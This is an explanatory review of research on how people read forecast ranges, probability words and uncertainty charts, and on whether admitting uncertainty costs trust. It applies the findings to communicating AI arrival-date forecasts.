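How readers interpret a range also depends on the probability attached to it. In *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, Rinne and Mazzocco (2013) told students, for example, that a town's yearly rainfall had a 95% chance of being within 12 inches of its average. The students then estimated the chance of its being within 3, 6 and 9 inches. They also saw 60%, 75% and 90% intervals. All four intervals came from essentially the same bell curve, so the right answer for 6 inches was always about 68%. A flat distribution best fit the answers of 32 of the 194 students after a 60% interval and 94 after a 95% interval. Those 94 students put the chance for 6 inches about 20 percentage points too low.

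Being good at mathematics did not stop students from assuming a flat shape. After the 95% interval, a flat shape fitted the answers of 52% of those with high scores on a maths test and 35% of those with low scores, which seems to conflict with what Dieckmann and colleagues found. However, the students had been told to answer within 20 seconds, and three answers are not much to infer a shape from. By contrast, *Public Understanding of Visual Representations of Uncertainty in Temperature Forecasts* found that people's assumptions about temperature ranges closely resembled a bell curve. Forecasters can't rely on readers to assume either shape.

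Both shapes are wrong for AI arrival dates. If the forecast is lognormal, with a 10% chance of arrival before 2028 and a 10% chance after 2040, its median is in autumn 2030, about a fifth of the way along the range. The table shows what three people would conclude from the same 80% interval.

| Assumed shape | Median | Chance of arrival by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Lognormal (the forecaster's) | Autumn 2030 | 53% |
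| Flat between the two dates | Mid-2034 | 28% |
| Symmetrical bell curve | Mid-2034 | 25% |

Both readers would put the chance of an early arrival at roughly half what the forecast gives it, and the reader with the more sophisticated picture of the range would do slightly worse. An AI forecast therefore needs its central date printed beside the range even more than a rainfall forecast does.

Readers may also judge which values in a range are likely by what they would like to be true. *Seeing What You Want to See* (Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues, 2017) reports two studies in which people's motives and worldviews affected which values in an ambiguous range they thought likely. Differences in numerical skill and reasoning ability did not explain this. Someone who thinks AI is overhyped could therefore read "2028 to 2040" as probably the late 2030s, while someone who fears it reads the range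 as probably 2028, and both could cite the same forecast. The effect weakened when the researchers made the correct interpretation clear, which is a good reason to do so on a subject as divisive as AI.

### The ends of the range

Once the outcome is known, people tend to judge a range as simply right or wrong. In *The boundary effect*, Teigen, Løhre and Hohle (2018) told 248 people about two geologists who had forecast how far a flood would spread. One gave a 50% chance of 4–7 km, and the other gave a 90% chance of 2–9 km. Both forecasts could come from the same distribution. The flood then reached 2, 3, 8 or 9 km, depending on the version people read. On a scale from 1 (completely wrong) to 7 (completely correct), people gave the wide forecast 6.1 on average and the narrow one 3.2, even though a 50% interval should miss half the time.

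Metaculus publishes 50% ranges, and in July 2026 its range for the first weakly general AI ended in November 2029. If that AI arrives in 2030, many people will say the forecasters got it wrong, though they had given a later date a one in four chance. People will call the AI Futures Project's 80% ranges right more often, even if its forecasts are no better. People who produce ranges can also neglect the percentage. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022), a review of research on how people express and understand uncertainty, describes software developers who gave equally wide ranges for how long tasks would take whether they were asked for 50%, 75% or 90% confidence.

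Headlines often keep only one end of a range, as in "as early as 2028". The closest experiments to this looked at how people use the word "can". When people learned that a set of batteries had lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours, they said that a battery "will" last 1.5 hours and "can" last 3.5, even if as few as 5–10% had lasted that long. But in some studies, people who were asked what probability "entirely possible" conveys put it at around 50%. A forecaster could say that AGI is "entirely possible" in 2028, meaning that 2028 is the early extreme of the range, and a reader could understand this as an even chance.

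"Can" also makes a forecast hard to refute. When Teigen and colleagues described the upper limit of a range as something that "can" happen, people accepted outcomes beyond the limit as consistent with the forecast. If a forecast said a milestone "could arrive as early as 2028", people would probably accept a 2027 arrival as consistent with it too, and nothing that happened after 2028 would contradict it.

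Readers also infer from a single limit whether a number is large or small. If a product costs between $100 and $150, "at least $100" makes it sound expensive and "less than $150" makes it sound affordable. By the same logic, "as early as 2028" should make a milestone seem close and "not before 2028" should make it seem distant, though both give the same earliest date. Teigen adds that listeners expect the true value to be near the stated limit, because a speaker with a much higher figure in mind would have named a higher limit. People probably took Hubinger's "over 10%" for the chance that AI kills everyone to mean slightly more than 10%, and to mean that the risk was high.

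Calling an estimate "certain" can lead people to read it as a limit. *Do claims about certainty make estimates less certain?* (Teigen and Juanchich, 2024) compared plain statements with statements that claimed certainty, in nine studies with 2,784 people. Most people took "200 lives will be saved" to mean exactly 200, but "it is certain that 200 will be saved" could mean anything from 200 to 600. Claiming certainty did not reliably make speakers more convincing. When one man said that a town was 50 miles away and another said he was certain of a similar distance, 58% of people thought the first man was more confident.

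### Intervals for averages and for single outcomes

Confidence intervals confuse researchers as well as the public. In *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues (2014) gave psychology researchers and students an example 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 0.4 for an average, along with six statements about it that the team considered false. The psychology researchers accepted 3.45 of the six on average, and first-year students, who had not yet studied statistical inference, accepted 3.51. Only 3% of the psychology researchers rejected all six.

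By the textbook definition, a 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that, over many repeated samples, gives intervals containing the true value 95% of the time. Strictly, this gives no probability for any single interval, yet 59% of the researchers agreed that the true average had a 95% probability of lying between 0.1 and 0.4. *Confidence as Forecast* (2026) argues that people who are scored on the probability they give for a particular interval containing the true value can sensibly say 95%, unless something about the interval tells them more. An interval from minus infinity to infinity, for example, is sure to contain it. On this view, reading METR's error bars as the probable range of the true value does little harm, as long as readers remember which quantity the bars describe.

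Forgetting the quantity is the more expensive mistake. Imagine a trial in which 400 programmers use an AI tool on hour-long tasks. On average it saves them 10 minutes, but the savings vary between programmers with a standard deviation of 20 minutes. The uncertainty about the average, called the standard error, is much smaller:

20 / √400 = 1 minute.

The 95% confidence interval for the average saving is about 8 to 12 minutes. If the savings follow a bell curve, the 95% prediction interval for one programmer runs from a loss of 29 minutes to a saving of 49, and about 31% of programmers lose time. Testing 40,000 programmers would narrow the confidence interval to about 12 seconds either side of the average but barely change the prediction interval. A manager who sees only "8 to 12 minutes" may expect the tool to help everyone.

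Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020) tested for this mistake in *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*, using an invented sport. The player who slid a boulder farthest over ice won 250 "Ice Dollars", and players could rent a special boulder that slid 104 metres on average, against 100 for the ordinary one. Single slides varied so much that the special boulder would win only 57% of the time. Some participants saw 95% confidence intervals for the two averages, which were each about two metres wide and did not overlap. Others saw 95% prediction intervals for single slides, which were about 60 metres wide and overlapped almost entirely.

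| What participants saw | Estimated chance of winning | Price they would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence intervals | 86% | 80 Ice Dollars |
| Prediction intervals | 67% | 50 Ice Dollars |
| Correct answer | 57% | 17.5 Ice Dollars |

The correct price is for someone who cares only about expected winnings. Both groups overvalued the special boulder, but people who saw confidence intervals overvalued it much more. Explaining both kinds of interval in the text beside the chart only partly helped, since people who saw confidence intervals were still willing to pay 72 Ice Dollars and the others 54.

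Readers could make the same mistake with Epoch AI's interval of 3.7x to 4.6x for the yearly growth of training compute, which describes the average over 14 years. Growth in a single year could easily fall outside it, so a forecaster who uses it as the range for next year's growth will be overconfident.

### Pairing words with numbers

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) and NATO have scales that attach fixed probability ranges to ordinary words. Teigen compares these scales.

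| Phrase | IPCC | EFSA | NATO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | 66–100% | 66–90% | 60–90% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 10–33% | 10–40% |
| Very (NATO: highly) unlikely | 0–10% | 5–10% | Under 10% |

The experts' median forecast in the 2022 tournament was a 3% chance of extinction from AI. That is both "unlikely" and "very unlikely" on the IPCC's scale, while EFSA would call it "extremely unlikely", its term for 1–5%.

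Tests of such scales often find large gaps between the official meanings and what readers understand. Several researchers recommend printing the number beside the word, which should help, but the word can still lead readers to an interpretation that doesn't match the number. When people were told that the sea would rise by 50–90 cm and asked to name an "improbable" rise, they typically chose 100 cm, which lies outside the range and has a probability close to zero. People still gave such answers when they had graphs of the distribution or a numerical explanation of the terms. Jenkins and colleagues therefore recommended putting the number first, as in "a 20% chance (unlikely)", so that readers interpret the word in light of the number.

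Collins and Mandel found that words also imply advice, and the effect can be large. In one experiment, people considered whether a migraine patient should try a controversial treatment. Nearly all recommended it when told there was "some possibility" it would help, but only a third did when told it was "quite uncertain" to help, though people take both phrases to mean about 30–35%. When given only a number, 58% recommended it. An AI forecaster who doesn't want to steer readers can pair the number with words that stress both that the event may happen and that it may not, such as "70% likely, but far from certain".

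### Wording that leaves less to guess

A note on how to read a range may not be enough to prevent misreading. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), nurses and shift planners used forecasts of care demand and staff absences that showed prediction intervals as bands. They could identify the days that needed action, but they confused the width of the band with the peaks and troughs of the forecast, even after reading a brief explanation. Earlier studies had found that people understood such displays without help, so the result may depend on the chart or the job. Still, it is safer to explain the range in the forecast sentence than in a note beside it.

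Teigen suggests giving a range with its probability and adding that a lower or higher value "cannot be ruled out". The same review, however, lists that phrase among those too vague to be useful. Numbers can replace it. Lifland's forecast of August 2026 for the Automated Coder might read:

"If nobody slows development, I think there is an 80% chance that this happens between mid-2027 and late 2070, and it is as likely to happen before 2030 as after. There is a 10% chance that it happens before mid-2027, and a 10% chance that it happens after 2070 or never."

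The stated probability shows that the range is one person's forecast of the event, not a spread of several people's guesses. The central date matters most here, because the midpoint of the range is 2049, nineteen years after Lifland's median. Giving the chance of a miss on each side tells readers that an arrival outside the range would not by itself prove the forecast wrong. It also lets headline writers say "a 10% chance by mid-2027" instead of "as early as 2027". The sentence is long, and nobody seems to have tested it as a whole on readers, but each part addresses a mistake that people made in the experiments.

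Readers of an average also need to know the share of individual cases that went the other way. For the imaginary trial, the full sentence would be "The tool saved 10 minutes a task on average, probably between 8 and 12, but about three programmers in ten lost time."

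## Which charts help people see forecast uncertainty

A chart can show a forecast's whole distribution, rather than just the few dates and probabilities that fit in a sentence. Readers can then look up the date that matters to them, though some designs make this much easier than others.

The table uses the earlier example of a lognormal forecast made in January 2027, with a median wait of five years and a σ of 1. It gives a 41% chance of arrival by the end of 2030.

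| Chart | What it shows | How to find the chance of arrival by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Error bar | A line from an early date to a late one, often with a mark at the median | Guess from where 2030 falls along the line |
| Density curve | Probability per year, as the height of a curve | Judge what share of the area lies to the left of 2031 |
| Cumulative curve | Probability of arrival by each date, as a rising curve | Go up from the end of 2030 to the curve, then across to the scale |
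| Fan chart | AI ability over time, with shaded bands around a central path | Find the milestone's level among the bands at the end of 2030 |
| Quantile dotplot | Equally likely dots, stacked above the dates | Count the dots before 2031 |
| Hypothetical outcome plot | An animation of possible dates, one per frame | Watch many frames and count the dates before 2031 |
| Bundle of simulated paths | One line for each run of a model | Count the lines that reach the milestone's level by then |

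Error bars help least because they don't show how the probability is distributed between their ends. The shading in a fan chart shows more, but people are poor at judging lightness. The blog post *forecast displays that emphasize uncertainty* (2021) therefore recommends a few distinct shades over a smooth fade, with each shade covering an easily understood share of the probability, as in the Bank of England's inflation charts.

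### Building a dotplot with 20 dots

To draw a quantile dotplot with 20 dots, the forecaster divides the probability into twentieths and puts a dot at the middle of each, which means at the 2.5% quantile, the 7.5% quantile and so on up to 97.5%. In the example, the first dot is

5e^(−1.96) ≈ 0.7 years away,

in September 2027. The table shows where all 20 fall.

| Year | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 | 2032 | 2033 | 2034–2039 | 2040 or later |
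|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

Eight of the 20 dots fall before the end of 2030, so the chance of arrival by then is 40%, very close to the exact figure. Six dots, or 30%, fall before the start of 2030. A planner who accepts a one in ten chance of being late counts two dots from the left and has to be ready before the third one, in the summer of 2028.

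Counting dots also works on any time axis. Switching to a logarithmic axis moves the peak of a density curve, but eight dots still fall before 2031.

### What the bus experiments found

Kay, Kola and colleagues introduced the quantile dotplot in *When (ish) is My Bus?* (2016), as part of a design for a phone app that predicts bus arrivals. They tested it on 541 people, most of whom already used such an app. Each person used a density curve, a row of 50 stripes, a dotplot with 20 dots and one with 100 dots. After a short tutorial on each chart, they estimated probabilities such as the chance that a bus would come within ten minutes.

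Estimates from the 20-dot chart were the most consistent. For a true probability of 50%, their standard deviation was about 11 percentage points, and Kay and colleagues estimated the improvement over the density curve at a factor of about 1.15, or one to three points. The 100-dot chart was no better than the density curve, probably because people stopped counting and judged the area instead. People were also more confident with 20 dots, and this was the only chart where more confident answers tended to be more accurate. These advantages are modest, and participants found the density curve more attractive.

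In *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) tested whether such charts also improve decisions. Each of the 408 participants used one of ten displays to decide, up to 40 times, when to leave for a bus stop. In one scenario, they earned 8 coins for each minute at home and 14 for each minute at brunch with friends, and lost 14 for each minute at the stop. Participants received real money for their coins, and after each choice they learned whether they had caught the bus.

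By the last round, people with 50-dot charts were making choices worth 97% of the best possible average payoff, five percentage points more than people who saw only a single predicted time. Their choices were also more consistent. The 20-dot charts and cumulative curves did nearly as well. The curves' result is surprising because earlier research had found that people needed training to read them and struggled to find an average on them. But riders could use these curves without finding the average, because Fernandes and colleagues drew them so that the height gave the chance that the bus was still to come.

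Instead of a chart, some participants saw a sentence giving the chance that the bus would arrive at a certain time or later. Sentences with a 60% or 99% chance worked almost as well as the best charts, but people who saw an 85% chance hardly improved with practice. A sentence like this gives only one point on the distribution, which may not be the one the decision depends on.

These results probably overstate how well the charts would work for AI forecasts. With the best displays, people's choices improved by about five points over the experiment as they saw how earlier ones had turned out. Most people who see a dotplot of AGI dates will have had no such practice, because AGI can arrive only once. In pilot studies for *From Delays to Densities* (Stokes, Sanker and colleagues, 2024), people who did not know what a dotplot was thought it looked vaguer than a density curve. Another group, who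 had been given an explanation, ranked the dotplot as more definite. A dotplot of AI forecasts therefore needs a caption such as "Each dot is a 5% chance".

### Reading a probability and making a decision

The best chart for reading a probability is not always the best for acting on it. Kale, Kay and Hullman (2020), in *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*, gave 622 people a game about a sports team. Each chart showed the points the team might score with and without a new player. Participants estimated how often the team would score more with the player, then decided whether to pay $1 million in game money for a better chance at a $3.17 million award. The team had a 50% chance of winning without the player, so the purchase was worthwhile only if the chance with the player was above

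50% + 1/3.17 ≈ 82%.

Dotplots led to the most accurate estimates, with an average error of 8.6 percentage points. The error was 12.4 points for density curves, 14.0 for animated outcomes and 14.8 for intervals. But density curves led to the best decisions overall. When the distributions were wide, people bought the player too readily, whichever chart they saw.

Each person used their chart both with and without a line marking the mean. Kale and colleagues suspected that the line would draw attention away from the uncertainty. It changed estimates by only about one percentage point, and on average it made decisions slightly worse. This is a weak argument against marking the median on an AI forecast, because the distributions in the game were symmetrical and anyone could find the middle without help. Readers of a skewed forecast need the median marked because they can't find it unaided.

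The participants' accounts help explain their errors. Of the 442 who described their method clearly enough to classify, 62% judged by the distance between the two distributions and did not mention their spread. Only 8% compared the distance with the spread. A designer can therefore make the same difference look important or trivial by changing the axis scale.

Results for animated outcomes conflict. In an earlier experiment cited by Kay and colleagues, people made some estimates better with animations than with error bars, but in the sports game they did no better with animations than with intervals or density curves. The best method was to count how often the result with the player beat the result without, but only 19 of the 121 people who saw animations described doing this. Counting also takes time, because someone who watches eight frames can answer only to the nearest eighth.

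*Decoupling Judgment and Decision Making* (Oral, Dragicevic and colleagues, 2023) compared people who only judged which option was better with people who made the equivalent decision, in two experiments with 601 participants in total. The first experiment was inconclusive. In the second, decisions were more accurate than judgements, the opposite of what Oral and colleagues expected from earlier research. The differences were small, but they are a reason not to choose a chart for policymakers only because people read it accurately in a test.

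If a chart is for a known decision, marking the deadline on it may help. The sports charts had a line at the score needed to win the award, and 36% of participants said they had looked at how much of a distribution lay beyond the line. If a government needs until 2030 to set up an inspectorate, a vertical line at 2030 would draw attention to the probability of arrival before then.

### Hurricane cones, bands and bundles of lines

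The cone on American hurricane maps shows where the centre of a storm will probably go. It widens because the position is harder to predict further ahead, but people can mistake this for the storm growing. They can also read the edge as the boundary between danger and safety, although the centre may leave the cone and a storm does damage far from its centre. People don't always see the edge as a sharp boundary, however. *Seeing Through the Forecast Clutter* (Zou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research which found that the edge influences people strongly but that they still imagine the risk fading gradually inside and beyond it.

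A fan chart of AI abilities widens further into the future. Someone could mistake the widening for faster progress, or the lower edge for a guaranteed minimum. If the fan covers 80% of the probability, there is typically a one in ten chance that AI abilities end up below it.

Drawing forecasts as separate lines avoids the edge that a shaded band has. Zou and colleagues tested this with temperature projections from 22 climate models, some of which they altered to make them evenly spread, bell-shaped or split into two clusters. In the first experiment, 440 participants (after exclusions) saw all 22 lines, nine representative lines, or one of two charts with a median and shaded bands. They then picked the picture that best matched how the projections were distributed.

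People who saw bands tended to choose a bell curve even when it was wrong, and they imagined a narrower range of plausible temperatures. When the projections were evenly spread, people who saw all 22 lines were 64 percentage points more likely to recognise this than people who saw a 50% band inside a 95% band. Nine lines also generally worked better than bands, but less well than 22 when the projections were evenly spread or formed two clusters.

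This advantage matters for AI because surveys have found one cluster of researchers near 0% and another near 100%, and a band would hide the gap between them. But readers can't always estimate probabilities by counting lines, as they can with dots. The nine lines included the highest and lowest of the 22, so treating each line as one chance in nine would make the extremes seem too likely. In a second experiment, Zou and colleagues made unusual projections thinner or fainter. People could still recognise the overall shape, but very faint lines made the range seem narrower, so fading the latest dates in a chart of AI forecasts would hide the tail.

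### Several forecasters on one chart

Comparisons of AI timelines often show forecasts from several people or groups side by side. In *Examining Interpretation Strategies for Multiple Forecast Visualizations with Two and Four Forecasts*, Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues (2026) studied how people combine multiple forecasts. They ran two experiments, each with 500 people, who predicted future events from charts of two or four forecasts. The charts showed the forecasts as medians, two kinds of band, density curves or animated outcomes.

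Many participants tried to average the forecasts by eye. Others picked one forecast and ignored the rest, which wasted information unless they had a reason to trust that forecaster more. Padilla and colleagues also found people relying on incidental features of the chart, such as the caps on the ends of error bars and the points where forecasts crossed.

In the AI Futures Project's forecasts for the Automated Coder, averaging the three medians gives about December 2028, almost the same as the median of the pooled forecasts. A reader who follows only one forecaster would get November 2027 from Kokotajlo or January 2030 from Lifland. The point where two forecasters' cumulative curves cross would be no better as a guide, because a crossing in 2035 means that both give the same probability of arrival by 2035, not that arrival is especially likely that year.

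Readers may also discount a forecast because it is far from the others. Sarma, Hedayati and Kay (2025), in *More Forecasts, More (Decision) Problems*, asked people to make decisions using sets of cumulative curves. When the curves were evenly spread, people gave more weight to the worst case than to the best. When most of the curves were near one end, people sometimes discounted the one that looked like an outlier. Readers could likewise discount one late AI forecast among several early ones, even if its author had the best record. Adding the pooled forecast to the chart would average the forecasts for readers and give the outlier its proper weight.

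With dozens of forecasts, a designer has to leave some out. *Striking a Balance* (2024) compared eight ways of drawing forecasts of deaths from a disease, using real COVID-19 forecasts from 24 to 44 models at a time. Two experiments, with 695 and 389 people, measured how well participants predicted the outcome, how much they trusted the chart and how surprised they were by what happened. Participants predicted best and were least surprised when the chart sorted the forecasts into eight clusters by their final values and showed one from each, which kept the outliers. They may have placed more trust in more heavily summarised charts, and no design was best on all 14 measures.

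People's trust in a chart doesn't reliably show whether they have understood its uncertainty band. Northeastern University's *Multiple Forecast Visualizations (MFVs)* describes three earlier studies of COVID-19 charts with 1,299 people. Padilla, who led the studies, found that people trusted intervals labelled 25% or 50% about as much as wider ones, but that the 95% intervals were the most likely to lead people to predict the wrong trend. Narrowing the band on an AI chart would therefore make the chart look more useful without making readers suitably cautious.

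The order in which people see forecasts may matter less than how many they look at. In *Effects of Forecast Order, Cost, and Risk on Decision Making*, Matzen, Stites and colleagues asked 192 people to decide whether to shut off a power line before high winds. Participants started with one wind forecast and could add up to 19 more. When extra forecasts were free, people typically looked at five or six, and it made no difference whether the first was extreme. When each extra forecast cost a cent, many people decided after the first, and an extreme first forecast led to worse decisions. Someone who sees a dramatic AI date in a headline and looks no further is in a similar position, although they could see other forecasts for free.

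### Faults to avoid in AI timeline charts

None of these experiments used AI forecasts, but they suggest several ways in which a timeline chart could mislead.

Readers can miss the uncertainty in a forecast when a chart prints the central date in large type away from the distribution. Kay and colleagues rejected a design with the predicted bus time at the right-hand edge of the screen because people could read it and skip the rest. Putting the time on the distribution made it harder to read one without seeing the other. A chart of an AI forecast should likewise mark the median on the curve or among the dots.

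Logarithmic axes suit AI abilities that grow by a steady percentage, because they turn such growth into a straight line. But they also change how uncertainty looks. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from about 2 to 20 hours, around a central estimate of nearly 5. The part above the central estimate is five times as long as the part below it on an ordinary axis, but only one and a half times as long on a logarithmic one. Both versions are correct, but people who judge by distance will think the upper limit on the logarithmic chart is much lower than it is. Printing the hours at each end of the bar would help.

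A straight line that continues past the last measurement can make a forecast look like data. In a forecast that extrapolates from Opus 4.5's time horizon, halving the assumed doubling time from seven months to three and a half brings a time horizon of one working month forward by a year and a half. A chart with only one of these lines hides that difference, so it should show several paths, dashed from the last measurement onwards. The paths should also be labelled to show whether they come from the forecasting model, which readers of *AI 2027* could not tell from the curve on its website.

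The right-hand edge is a particular problem for skewed forecasts. Suppose that the forecaster in the example adds a 10% chance that the milestone never arrives, and draws a density curve that stops at the start of 2040. A quarter of the probability is now missing, 15% because it lies later and 10% because "never" has no place on a time axis. Someone who takes the visible area for the whole would put the chance of arrival by the end of 2030 at

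37% / 75% ≈ 50%,

instead of 37%. Nothing in the shape of the curve would reveal the mistake.

A cumulative curve makes it easier to see that some probability lies beyond the chart's last date, provided that its scale goes up to 100%. If the curve reaches only 75% at the edge of the chart, a note can divide the remaining 25% between "later" and "never". On a dotplot, the forecaster can put three dots in a box marked "2040 or later" and two in a box marked "never". Fernandes and colleagues used a similar method for buses that were too far off to fit on the screen. They kept the predicted times of those buses visible at the screen's right edge.

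Bus passengers had already noticed that arrival forecasts left out the chance of a bus never coming. When Kay and colleagues asked 172 app users about their worst experiences, one described a bus that was "perpetually 9 minutes away" and then vanished from the app. The passenger had let other buses go by while waiting for it, and could have left half an hour earlier.

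## Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Forecasters may hesitate to publish their uncertainty, even when they can express it clearly, because readers might trust them less. Lifland had this worry about a warning on the *AI 2027* timelines model, and it is common among experts. Many doctors are reluctant to tell patients how uncertain the evidence for a treatment is, and journalists often leave out the uncertainty in scientific findings. One group of researchers argued that more openness about uncertainty "does more harm than good". *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments, with 5,780 people, that tested whether communicating uncertainty reduces trust.

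### The number and the people behind it

Van der Bles and colleagues measured trust in a number separately from trust in its source. A reader who learns that a figure could be far from the true value has good reason to rely on it less, but may think no worse of the statisticians for saying so. For a forecaster worried about their reputation, trust in the source is the more relevant measure.

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 people out of work. Others also saw either a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.5 with the estimate alone, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the vague sentence. Average trust in the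 writers of the report was 4.6 with the estimate alone or the range, and 4.2 with the vague sentence.

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, ran a similar test on 10,519 people in 12 countries during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught the disease needed hospital care. Some also saw a range of 10% to 34%, and others saw a vague statement of uncertainty. The table shows the change in trust, in standard deviations, compared with giving no uncertainty. Its first row pools four of the 2020 experiments.

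| | Number, with a range | Number, with a vague sentence | Source, with a range | Source, with a vague sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Bles and colleagues | −0.15 | −0.55 | −0.03 | −0.21 |
| Kerr and colleagues | −0.11 | −0.19 | −0.04 | −0.09 |

A change of 0.15 standard deviations is small. If one person who saw the range and one who did not are picked at random, the one who saw the range will trust the number less about 54% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. For the vague sentence, the figure is 65%. Neither study found a reliable effect of ranges on trust in the source.

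The remaining 2020 experiment took place on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers of a real article about unemployment answered a short survey. Some had read that the rate rose to 3.9%, and others that it rose to "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Readers who saw the range considered the figure less certain, but they trusted it and the statisticians behind it as much as the other readers did.

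Another of the experiments compared seven ways of expressing the uncertainty in a fall in unemployment, and found that the format mattered. A range printed beside the central estimate barely reduced trust in the number. A range without the central estimate reduced it by about half a point on the seven-point scale, as did a plus-or-minus figure. Writing "an estimated 116,000" didn't reduce trust, but readers didn't notice that it expressed any uncertainty. Readers in a later experiment missed the uncertainty in "around" too. They would probably also overlook the "around" in Kokotajlo's "around 2030", whereas a range beside the date would give them more information with little loss of trust.

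Doubling the width of the range did not make the number seem more uncertain. Van der Bles and colleagues suggest this was because people had no idea how wide a range for unemployment ought to be. This is a problem for AI forecasters, whose ranges are far wider than any in these experiments. In August 2026, Lifland's 80% interval for the Automated Coder ran from 10 months away to 44 years away, a factor of about 53. Readers who notice only that there is a range may trust the median of such a forecast much more than they should, so it may help to tell them that the range is unusually wide.

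A very wide range could also reduce trust more than a narrow one. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (Gretton and Mastroianni, 2025), a commentary from the Canadian government, describes an experiment on communicating the risk of side effects from an acne medicine. People found the speaker less credible when the risk was given as a range, except when the range was fairly narrow and the speaker was a local doctor.

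People may be more forgiving of uncertainty about the future than about present facts such as unemployment and hospital rates. Kerr and colleagues tested this on 2,309 people in Britain in May 2020. Some read that about 555 people a day had died of COVID-19 in the past week, with or without a range of 439 to 698. Others read a forecast of 591 a day for the coming week, with or without a range of 371 to 1,081. People thought the forecast was less certain than the current figure even when neither had a range, but they trusted it just as much. Adding a range did not significantly change trust in the number or its source, while a vague statement of uncertainty lowered trust in the number.

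This is the closest of these experiments to an AI forecast, though its forecast was for only a week ahead. Kerr and colleagues cite an earlier study with a conflicting result, in which people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths expressed less trust in scientists generally than people who saw a single number.

### An average of zero

*The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 experimental studies and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source. Twenty-three of the studies found no significant effect in either direction. The other five did, and chance alone would normally produce only one or two, which suggests that admitting uncertainty does affect trust in some circumstances.

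The review also found faults in these experiments. Measuring the effect of admitting uncertainty requires a control group that reads the same message without the admission. But some control messages claimed certainty, while others didn't mention uncertainty. Admitting uncertainty is more likely to compare well with a false claim of certainty than with no mention of uncertainty, so the two comparisons measure different effects. According to *How to reliably report uncertain data. A scientific meta-analysis* (2026), an article in the Polish media magazine Reporterzy.info, 18 of the 28 control messages also contained hedges such as "about" or "maybe", which would tend to hide any effect. Only seven studies were free of the major faults. They too showed no overall effect, but so few studies could easily miss a small one.

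Most of the experiments also used invented communicators, such as an imaginary health authority, so readers had no long-standing trust in them to lose. A well-known AI forecaster has admirers and critics who remember earlier predictions, and both may react differently from people reading about a stranger. Almost all the studies measured trust once, immediately after people read the message.

### Disagreement does more harm than a range

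Some of the conflicting results make more sense when the kinds of uncertainty are separated. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) sorted 68 experiments with 38,947 participants by the kind of uncertainty in their messages. Technical uncertainty means error ranges and probabilities. Consensus uncertainty means disagreement among experts or conflicting evidence. The other two kinds are known gaps in knowledge and the general possibility that scientific conclusions will change.

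Most of the harmful effects came from messages about disagreement, which never had a positive overall effect. Gustafson and Rice found no harm from technical uncertainty, although they list one experiment on chemical hazards in which it raised trust and lowered perceived expertise. Someone who admits doubt can seem both more honest and less competent. Admitting gaps in knowledge had mixed effects.

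Gustafson and Rice offer several reasons why disagreement among experts might be worse than the other three kinds of uncertainty. People seem to prefer vague information to conflicting information. They may also average the experts' opinions, so a dissenter would move the average. And only disagreement gives people direct evidence against the claim.

But not all of the "harm" they counted was a loss of trust. Many of the experiments found that people who read about a disagreement concluded that experts were less certain, which is a fair conclusion. Fewer experiments found that the experts or their message lost credibility. Someone who hears one AI researcher say 2030 and another say 2060 should become less confident of 2030, but needn't think less of either researcher.

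*A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) averaged the effects reported in 43 articles instead of counting results. Admitting gaps in knowledge raised credibility slightly, by 0.09 standard deviations, while disagreement and technical uncertainty had no reliable effect on it. People's attitudes to the subject itself became slightly worse, by 0.12 with disagreement and 0.15 with technical uncertainty. The result for technical uncertainty seems to contradict Gustafson and Rice, but it comes from only three studies. Both reviews found that ranges do not generally damage credibility. They differ on how much damage open disagreement does, and it probably does a little.

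The effect also depends on whether experts contradict each other or agree that the matter is uncertain. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a research review, describes a study of a supposed link between aluminium and Alzheimer's disease. Experts were seen as less credible when half of them asserted the link and half denied it than when they all agreed that it was uncertain. Both messages leave the reader equally unsure about aluminium, so the conflict itself must have reduced trust in them.

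### Readers who already have an opinion

An average effect of zero can result from opposite reactions that cancel out. In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) asked people what they believed about COVID-19 vaccines (600 people) or changes in extreme weather (1,001 people). Participants then read evidence pointing one way or the other, with or without a statement of uncertainty. The statement lowered trust in both the information and its source when the evidence fitted participants' beliefs, but raised trust when the evidence went against them. People on both sides of each question reacted this way, and the study found no sign that their opinions moved further apart.

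Van der Bles and colleagues had found no such pattern in an experiment on migration figures. People who disliked immigration trusted the figures less, but being told about the uncertainty affected them no differently from anyone else. One likely reason is that everyone in that experiment read the same figure, which could confirm or contradict either side's opinion because it was the lowest for years but still showed a rising population. The study by Dries and colleagues is the better test because it gave people evidence that clearly supported one view.

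If the result carries over to AI, a forecaster who adds a wide range to a median of 2030 will lose some trust among readers who already expect AGI soon and gain some among sceptics. The readers who lose trust are likely to be the forecaster's regular followers and the first to reply, so the loss of trust may look greater than it is. Sceptics who find the forecast more reasonable than they expected are less likely to write in.

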